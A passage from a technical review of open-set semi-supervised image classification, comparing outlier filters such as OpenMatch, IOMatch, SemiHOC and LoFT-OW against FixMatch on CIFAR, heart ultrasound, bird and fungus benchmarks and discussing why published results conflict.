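| ImageNet-30 | 5% | 56.1% | 88.8% | 71.6% | 86.7% | 90.3% |

In all 11 settings of the benchmark, OpenMatch was less accurate than FixMatch and IOMatch was more accurate. OpenMatch and IOMatch both have outlier detectors, but IOMatch also trains on the images it doesn't accept as seen-class. Its lead over FixMatch was 6 to 11 points with the fewest labels and at most 1.5 points with the most.

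However, FixMatch is no longer the strongest method without an outlier detector. CoMatch and SimMatch, which also learn from the similarities between images, reached 83.7% and 82.8% on ImageNet-30 with 1% of the labels, nearly as high as IOMatch. With 5% of the labels, SimMatch beat IOMatch, reaching 91.9%. On CIFAR-100 with 50 seen classes and five labels per class, SimMatch's 55.1% was still well below IOMatch's 59.5%. Some of the apparent benefit of handling outliers may therefore come from using a better semi-supervised method.

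*CaliMatch* reports better results for OpenMatch. Its tests use more labels, from 50 per class on SVHN to 400 per class on CIFAR-10, and its results are averages over five runs. These are the accuracies when 30% of the unlabeled pool comes from unseen classes.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 85.8% | 77.0% | 60.2% | 39.7% |
| MTCF | 89.3% | 82.2% | 66.9% | 44.5% |
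| FixMatch | 95.3% | 88.1% | 68.7% | 46.1% |
| OpenMatch | 96.6% | 88.0% | 69.7% | 46.9% |
| IOMatch | 95.7% | 89.1% | 69.4% | 46.3% |
| SCOMatch | 95.8% | 90.3% | 66.3% | 44.1% |
| CaliMatch | 96.8% | 90.3% | 72.3% | 47.5% |

OpenMatch beat FixMatch on three of the four data sets here. When 60% of the unlabeled pool came from unseen classes, it beat FixMatch on all four, by 0.7 to 1.5 points. These leads are small, but on SVHN they are several times the variation between runs. Every method, including FixMatch without a detector, beat the supervised baseline in all eight settings.

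Better outlier detection didn't reliably lead to better classification in these tests. On CIFAR-10, with 60% of the unlabeled images from unseen classes, OpenMatch and IOMatch both reached 86.2% accuracy, although OpenMatch's F1 score for detecting unseen-class images was 0.88 and IOMatch's was 0.16. SCOMatch had an F1 score of 0.50 and an accuracy of 86.8%. On CIFAR-100, MTCF's detector accepted almost every test image as seen-class, yet MTCF beat the baseline by 3 to 7 points.

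### Why the results conflict

The number of labels clearly matters. The benchmark of Chen and colleagues varies it while keeping the code and class splits the same. On CIFAR-100 with 50 seen classes, OpenMatch trailed FixMatch by 7.8 points with five labels per class and by 3.4 with 25. With few labels, a detector has little to learn from and can reject most of the useful images. The narrower gap with more labels fits OpenMatch's small leads in *CaliMatch*, where labels are more plentiful.

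But the number of labels can't explain all the differences between studies. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues report that OpenMatch beats FixMatch by about 6 to 11 points with 20 labels per class, while Chen and colleagues report that it trails by 29 points with 25 labels per class. The seen classes differ, but that alone seems unlikely to reverse the order. And with 100 labels per class on CIFAR-100, OpenMatch's accuracy collapsed in the SeFOSS comparison but not in *CaliMatch*.

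Wallin and colleagues showed that using extra labeled images to choose the final network also makes a large difference to accuracy. Their main results use the median of each run's last five evaluations. When they instead kept the OpenMatch network with the best validation accuracy, as its official code does, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with 2,500 labels and CIFAR-10 outliers rose from 20.8% to 63.3%. That was still well below FixMatch's 72.0%, and OpenMatch still failed to detect noise. The validation set had 50 images per class, or 5,000 in all, twice the number of training labels. When SeFOSS used those images for training instead, its accuracy rose from 68.5% to 76.2%.

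When a run collapses, validation can recover an earlier network, but this helps only if that network was accurate. Chen and colleagues also picked the network with the best validation accuracy, and OpenMatch still reached only 47.3% on CIFAR-10 with five labels per class. *CaliMatch* used 10% of the training data for validation, which may have helped OpenMatch by allowing a better choice of settings, but nobody has rerun those tests with fewer validation labels.

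Within individual papers, the make-up of the pool measurably affects accuracy. He and colleagues showed that both adding unseen-class images and removing seen-class ones lower accuracy, and Wallin and colleagues showed that FixMatch tolerates moderate contamination when seen-class images are plentiful. But something other than the pool's make-up must have contributed to FixMatch's poor result in the re-evaluation. The pool there had only about 5,000 seen-class images, yet FixMatch still reached only 60.3% with 25,000 seen-class images and 5,000 unseen-class ones.

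Wallin and colleagues suggest that earlier papers got poor results from FixMatch because those papers used different settings from the original work, such as fewer training steps. Training length is a plausible explanation, but Wallin and colleagues didn't test it by retraining FixMatch with fewer steps. They found no large gains from training SeFOSS for longer.

Comparing step counts can also be misleading because batch sizes differ. *CaliMatch* trains for 500,000 steps with 50 unlabeled images per step, or 25 million images counting repeats. SeFOSS trains on CIFAR-10 for 400,000 steps with 448 unlabeled images per step, or about 179 million. FixMatch may therefore have had more room to improve in the *CaliMatch* tests.

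The clean-pool results in the re-evaluation also suggest a training problem. FixMatch reached 61.2% on five classes with 100 labels, although Sohn and colleagues had reached 86.2% on all ten CIFAR-10 classes with 40. Unseen classes can't be responsible, because neither pool had any. The network, the training schedule and the smaller pool could all have contributed, but the published results don't show how much each one did.

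Explanations based on FixMatch's threshold and image distortions are weaker still. He and colleagues attribute FixMatch's sensitivity to its fixed confidence threshold, but FreeMatch, which adapts its threshold, lost more accuracy on CIFAR-10, dropping 32.0 points between r = 0 and r = 1.

Wallin and colleagues think mixup, which blends images and their labels, made MixMatch more vulnerable to outliers than FixMatch, while He and colleagues think it made ICT more robust. In the re-evaluation, MixMatch also lost far less accuracy than FixMatch, falling only from 73.1% to 67.6% on CIFAR-10. Neither group tested the same method with and without mixup.

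## Filters on uncurated data and with pre-trained models

Most of the tests described so far use artificial pools with a known share of unseen-class images. In images collected from a hospital or the web, that share would be unknown. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the unseen vehicles also look quite unlike the seen animals, whereas two species of bird may differ only in a wing bar.

The labeled classes are also usually the same size, while real collections have common and rare classes. A seen class looks the same in the labeled set as in the unlabeled pool because both come from one source. In practice, a hospital might label scans of its sickest patients and leave routine scans unlabeled.

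### Heart scans from routine care

Huang and colleagues, who proposed Fix-A-Step, built the Heart2Heart benchmark from uncurated heart ultrasound images. The task is to recognize which view of the heart an image shows. One scan produces dozens of images from different angles, and nobody records the view, so a doctor has to find the right images before measuring anything.

The labeled set comes from 56 scans in Boston and covers four views. The unlabeled pool has 353,500 images from 5,486 routine scans, which commonly include at least nine views, so it should contain several unseen classes in unknown proportions. The patients also differ. About half of the labeled patients have severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, compared with less than 10% of the general population. Valves with severe stenosis look thicker in two of the four views, so a filter trained on the labeled set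 could mistake images of healthy valves for an unseen class and reject them.

Huang and colleagues compared OpenMatch with two older methods and Fix-A-Step, which has no outlier detector. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, on three splits of the data.

| Method | Balanced accuracy on the three splits | Average training time |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMatch | 94.5%, 94.6%, 93.2% | 19 hours |
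| Π-Model with Fix-A-Step | 95.3%, 95.1%, 95.7% | 4 hours |
| VAT with Fix-A-Step | 95.6%, 95.3%, 95.7% | 6 hours |

OpenMatch was about 1.3 points behind Fix-A-Step, even though OpenMatch had 100 tuning trials per split and Fix-A-Step had none of its own. But the methods differ in much more than the filter. A fairer test of filtering would switch off OpenMatch's detector and leave everything else unchanged.

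Huang and colleagues then tested the Boston-trained classifiers on 7,231 images from 17 UK hospitals and 2,000 from a hospital in France. Balanced accuracy was 90% to 94% on the UK images but only 60% to 85% on the French ones. Fix-A-Step improved all three of its base methods in both countries. However, the French images have a different range of brightness, and when the researchers corrected for this, Fix-A-Step's advantage there almost disappeared for two of the three methods. Some of its benefit in France had probably come from coping with brightness, which is unrelated to unseen views.

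### Birds and fungi

*A Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning for Fine-Grained Classification* (Su, Cheng and Maji, 2021) uses photographs of wild birds and fungi. The bird collection has 5,959 labeled images of 200 species, 26,640 unlabeled images of the same species and 122,208 unlabeled images of 800 other species. The fungus collection has 4,141 labeled images of 200 species, 13,166 unlabeled images of the same species and 64,871 unlabeled images of 1,194 others. Among the 200 labeled species in each collection, the most common has eight to ten times as many training images as the rarest.

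Unseen species therefore make up about 82% of the bird pool. To reduce their share to 10% while keeping 80% of the seen-class images, a filter would have to remove more than 98% of the unseen-class images.

Su and colleagues trained each method with and without the unseen-class images, keeping the seen-class images in both cases, so their comparison avoids the confound in many CIFAR tests. They also compared networks trained from scratch with networks pre-trained on ImageNet. "Self-training" here means training one network on the labeled images, then training a second to match the first network's soft predictions on the unlabeled pool. MoCo is a self-supervised method similar to SimCLR. The table gives accuracy on the 200 seen fungus species.

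| Method | From scratch, seen species only | From scratch, with unseen species | Pre-trained, seen species only | Pre-trained, with unseen species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 31.0% | 31.0% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Pseudo-labeling | 19.4% | 15.2% | 51.5% | 52.4% |
| FixMatch | 32.2% | 25.2% | 56.3% | 51.2% |
| Self-training | 32.7% | 32.5% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| MoCo, then self-training | 39.4% | 48.6% | 58.2% | 55.9% |

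Pre-training helped much more than any use of the unlabeled pool. In a network trained from scratch, the unseen species raised accuracy by 9.2 points when MoCo learned general features from them, but with a pre-trained network they lowered it by 2.3 points. The pre-trained network had presumably learned most of those features already, so a filter that discards the unseen species would lose less.

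FixMatch lost 5.1 points with the pre-trained network and fell below the supervised baseline. On the birds, it lost 7.7 points and also ended below the baseline. A perfect filter would recover those losses. Self-training lost only 1.2 points on fungi and nothing on birds without any filter, perhaps because its first network never learns from its own pseudo-labels. (FixMatch also ran with smaller batches than its designers used, which hurt it in this study.)

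FixMatch and pseudo-labeling both use a confidence threshold, but Su and colleagues did not test a trained outlier detector. *Exploration and Exploitation of Unlabeled Data for Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (2023) later reported that its method beat earlier open-set methods on both collections.

Raising the pseudo-labeling threshold reduced the harm from unseen bird species, but this worked well only with a network pre-trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs. That network had already learned 1,248 bird species, some of which also occur in the test collection, so it may have recognized some of the "unseen" birds. A user whose species are new to the network wouldn't have this advantage.

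The bird collection also marked which pool images belonged to seen species. *The Semi-Supervised iNaturalist Challenge at the FGVC8 Workshop* (2021) describes the collection's successor, which has about 330,000 images of 2,439 species. It mixes seen and unseen species in a single pool without marking which images are which, though each pool image has a coarse taxonomic label.

### A higher-level label instead of rejection

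A bird of an unknown species can still be classified as a bird, and often as a warbler or a gull. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) uses these broader classes to avoid having to either accept or reject an image. Its method, SemiHOC, needs a tree of classes with the seen species at the leaves, and should place an image of an unseen species at the right branch.

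Ordinary confidence thresholds don't work well for this. When the network placed an image at a branch, its confidence said almost nothing about whether the placement was correct. But 59% of those placements were either correct or merely too general. SemiHOC therefore adds up the probabilities of everything at or below a branch c, and assigns the branch as a pseudo-label if

$$\sum_{c'\,\in\,\text{subtree}(c)} p(c'\mid u) > 0.95$$

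Suppose the network gives an image a probability of 0.40 for one known warbler species, 0.35 for another, 0.22 for "some other warbler" and 0.03 for a finch. No single class reaches the 0.95 threshold, but the three warbler probabilities add up to 0.97, so the network trains on the label "warbler" without specifying a species.

The loop that reinforces mistakes appears here too. As training continued, unknown species got more and more specific labels, until the network classified them as known species. Wallin and colleagues noticed that correct labels for a branch are mostly assigned early and wrong ones later. SemiHOC stops assigning a label once the number of new assignments has dropped to 1% of its first peak. In one run, good settings of this rule let through about 80% of all assignments but only about 10% of the wrong ones.

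All versions used fixed features from DINOv2, a network pre-trained without labels. The table shows the average number of steps in the tree between the predicted and true positions on iNaturalist 2019, so lower is better.

| Training | 10 labels per class, seen | 10 labels, unseen | 50 labels per class, seen | 50 labels, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled set only | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
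| Ordinary pseudo-labels | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| SemiHOC | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

SemiHOC placed unseen species better than ordinary pseudo-labels did, but it was no better on seen species. On a larger bird collection, it was slightly worse on seen species than training on the labeled set alone, by 0.01 steps with 10 or 50 labels per class.

Correct labels for the unseen species could help more. Training on every seen-class image with its true label, and on no unseen-class images, gave a distance of 0.72 on seen species. When Wallin and colleagues added the unseen-class images, which a perfect filter would have removed, and supplied the correct branch for each, the distance fell to 0.58. The two runs used different training procedures, so the extra images may not explain the whole difference.

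### Scoring the pool before training begins

An ordinary filter has to judge the pool with a network that is still learning from it. A pre-trained model can score every image before training starts. CLIP, a vision-language model, learned from pairs of images and captions to give matching pairs similar features. To classify an image, one compares its features I(u) with the text features T_k of a phrase such as "a photo of a horse", for each of the K seen classes:

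$$p_k(u)=\frac{e^{\text{sim}(I(u),T_k)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{\text{sim}(I(u),T_j)/T}}$$

Here T is a temperature. These zero-shot probabilities need no labeled images. If the filter uses a frozen copy of CLIP, training the classifier to label one truck as a horse can't raise the next truck's score, so this part of the feedback loop is gone.

However, the filter's mistakes then become permanent, because a rejected image is not reconsidered later as it would be in FixMatch. As with any softmax, an image of a truck can still get a high score for "horse" if the other animal classes fit even worse.

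Freezing a network helps less if it has learned only from the labeled set, because a small labeled set then limits the filter. *Prompt-Driven Efficient Open-Set Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2022) freezes a network trained this way.

### LoFT-OW's two stages

Huang, Chen and Su (2026), in *LoFT*, combine zero-shot filtering with a second filter that changes during training. They start from CLIP or OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of it, and train small added modules with 0.18 million parameters, out of about 150 million in the CLIP version. LoFT is the version for clean pools and LoFT-OW the one for pools with outliers. LoFT-OW handles an unlabeled image as follows:

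1. Before training, discard the image for good if its zero-shot confidence is 0.95 or lower.
2. During training, skip it whenever the fine-tuned model's confidence is 0.6 or lower.
3. If that confidence is above 0.95, train on the top class as a hard pseudo-label.
4. If it is between 0.6 and 0.95, train on the full set of predicted probabilities instead.

The model that applies the second filter also learns from the images it accepts, which brings back some of the feedback loop. But the model can reinforce mistakes only on images that passed the first stage.

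Huang and colleagues also give a geometric argument for using pre-trained features. If a class accepts features within an angle θ of its center, and an outlier's features point in a random direction in d dimensions, the chance of accepting the outlier is at most

$$e^{-\frac{d}{2}\cos^2\theta}$$

With d = 512 and cos θ = 0.3, the formula gives a probability of about one in ten billion. Real outliers don't point in random directions, though. An unseen warbler, for example, will lie close to the seen ones. In the paper's own tests on six sets of outliers, confidence from the fine-tuned models had an average AUROC of 83.8% with CLIP and 86.5% with OpenCLIP, compared with 73.6% for the better of two earlier methods. These results are still far below the near-perfect separation that the formula suggests.

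The main tests used long-tailed data, in which a few classes are common and many are rare. Huang and colleagues mixed photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, into the pool for LoFT-OW but not for LoFT. The table gives accuracy on the seen classes. For CIFAR-100, it also gives the ratio between the largest and smallest classes and the number of labels in the largest class.

| Data | CLIP, labels only | CLIP, LoFT | CLIP, LoFT-OW | OpenCLIP, labels only | OpenCLIP, LoFT | OpenCLIP, LoFT-OW |
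|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 10 to 1, 50 labels | 75.5% | 78.8% | 76.5% | 78.0% | 81.8% | 79.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 10 to 1, 150 labels | 79.7% | 81.1% | 79.9% | 81.7% | 83.2% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 to 1, 50 labels | 74.0% | 75.3% | 73.6% | 75.3% | 78.4% | 75.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 20 to 1, 150 labels | 78.4% | 79.3% | 78.6% | 81.1% | 81.2% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet-127 | 71.7% | 73.3% | 73.1% | 72.5% | 73.9% | 74.2% |

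FixMatch trained from scratch reached 45.2% in the first setting, so pre-training accounts for most of the accuracy here. LoFT-OW gained little over the same pre-trained model fine-tuned on the labels alone. Across all 16 CIFAR-100 settings, including some with differently balanced pools, the median gain was 0.3 points. LoFT-OW was slightly worse than fine-tuning on the labels alone in three of these settings, so it wasn't strictly safe. On ImageNet-127, it gained 1.4 points with CLIP and 1.7 with OpenCLIP.

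Huang and colleagues didn't train on the contaminated pool without a filter, so it is unclear how much harm the filters prevented. They did vary the second cut-off in the first CLIP setting. At 0.1, which lets nearly everything through, accuracy was 75.6%, about the same as with labels alone. Accuracy peaked at 76.5% with a cut-off of 0.6, so the second stage helped by about a point at best. At 0.7, accuracy fell to 75.2%, erasing the gain.

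Huang and colleagues describe COCO's classes as separate from the seen ones, but COCO and CIFAR-100 both include elephants, buses and bicycles, so some of the supposed outliers probably belonged to seen classes.

### When some class names are missing

In *Vocabulary-Incomplete Unsupervised Vision-Language Model Adaptation*, Qin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested filters in a related setting with no labeled images. They adapted CLIP to eight image collections while withholding 20%, 30% or 40% of the class names. Images of the unnamed classes stayed in the pool, and CLIP could pseudo-label them only as one of the named classes.

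Two of the methods tested, MCM and BGAT, are filters adapted from work on outlier detection. MCM selects images by how well they match the class names. BGAT fits two overlapping distributions to the scores and uses them to set its cut-off. FPL has no outlier filter and trains on the images with the most confident predictions for each class. The table gives average accuracy over the eight datasets.

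| Method | 20% of names missing | 30% missing | 40% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 54.8% | 54.8% | 54.8% |
| FPL | 55.8% | 54.8% | 54.6% |
| MCM | 51.4% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| BGAT | 52.8% | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| LSR | 58.5% | 57.7% | 57.1% |

Both filters made CLIP perform worse than leaving it unchanged. Qin and colleagues' method, LSR, keeps the images of missing classes in training. It groups the pool into twice as many clusters as class names and uses the clusters as additional classes.

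This result is weaker evidence against filtering than it looks. The test covered all classes, and the missing names were available again at test time. Even with a perfect filter, training would have tuned CLIP only to the given names, which can make it worse at recognizing the other classes. The averages also don't separate out accuracy on the classes whose names were given, which is what matters for safety.

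### Rare and unusual seen-class images

A filter with one cut-off for all classes will probably discard a larger share of images from rare classes, because networks tend to have lower confidence on classes with few examples. Suppose a pool has 400 images of a common bird and 40 of a rare one, and the filter keeps 90% of the first and 50% of the second. It keeps 86% of the seen-class images overall, but the imbalance between the two birds grows from 10:1 to 18:1.

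The evidence for this is indirect. In the long-tailed CIFAR-10 test described earlier, replacing FixMatch's confidence rule with an energy rule doubled the share of correctly pseudo-labeled images in the three rarest classes. The confidence rule had evidently been excluding or mislabeling many of them. Mislabeling may matter as much as exclusion, since *LoFT* found that networks trained from scratch were especially overconfident on rare classes. An image of a rare bird can then pass the filter with the wrong label. Pre-training greatly reduced this overconfidence, which is why *LoFT* uses the same cut-offs for every class.

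LSR drops clusters with very few images, assuming they are noise. When Qin and colleagues made this rule ten times stricter, accuracy on aircraft types fell from 18.6% to 16.2%, even though all the types in that collection are equally common. In an unbalanced pool, the smallest clusters might well be the rare classes. SemiHOC's early cut-off could also discard images of seen species that the network learns late.

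In Heart2Heart, every method with per-class results did badly on four-chamber views. In one of the three splits, the classifier trained only on labels recognized 98.0% of the French two-chamber views but 28.8% of the four-chamber ones. FixMatch recognized 34.1% of the four-chamber views, and 36.3% with Fix-A-Step. Huang and colleagues suspect that this split had too few labeled four-chamber views. They give no per-class results for OpenMatch, so these figures don't show whether a filter makes the problem worse.

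Nobody appears to have measured how often a filter discards images from each seen class in any of these collections, or how often it discards unusual images of common classes, such as healthy valves when most of the labeled ones are diseased. The per-class rates would be easy to obtain for the birds and fungi, because Su and colleagues have the true species of every seen-class image in the pool.
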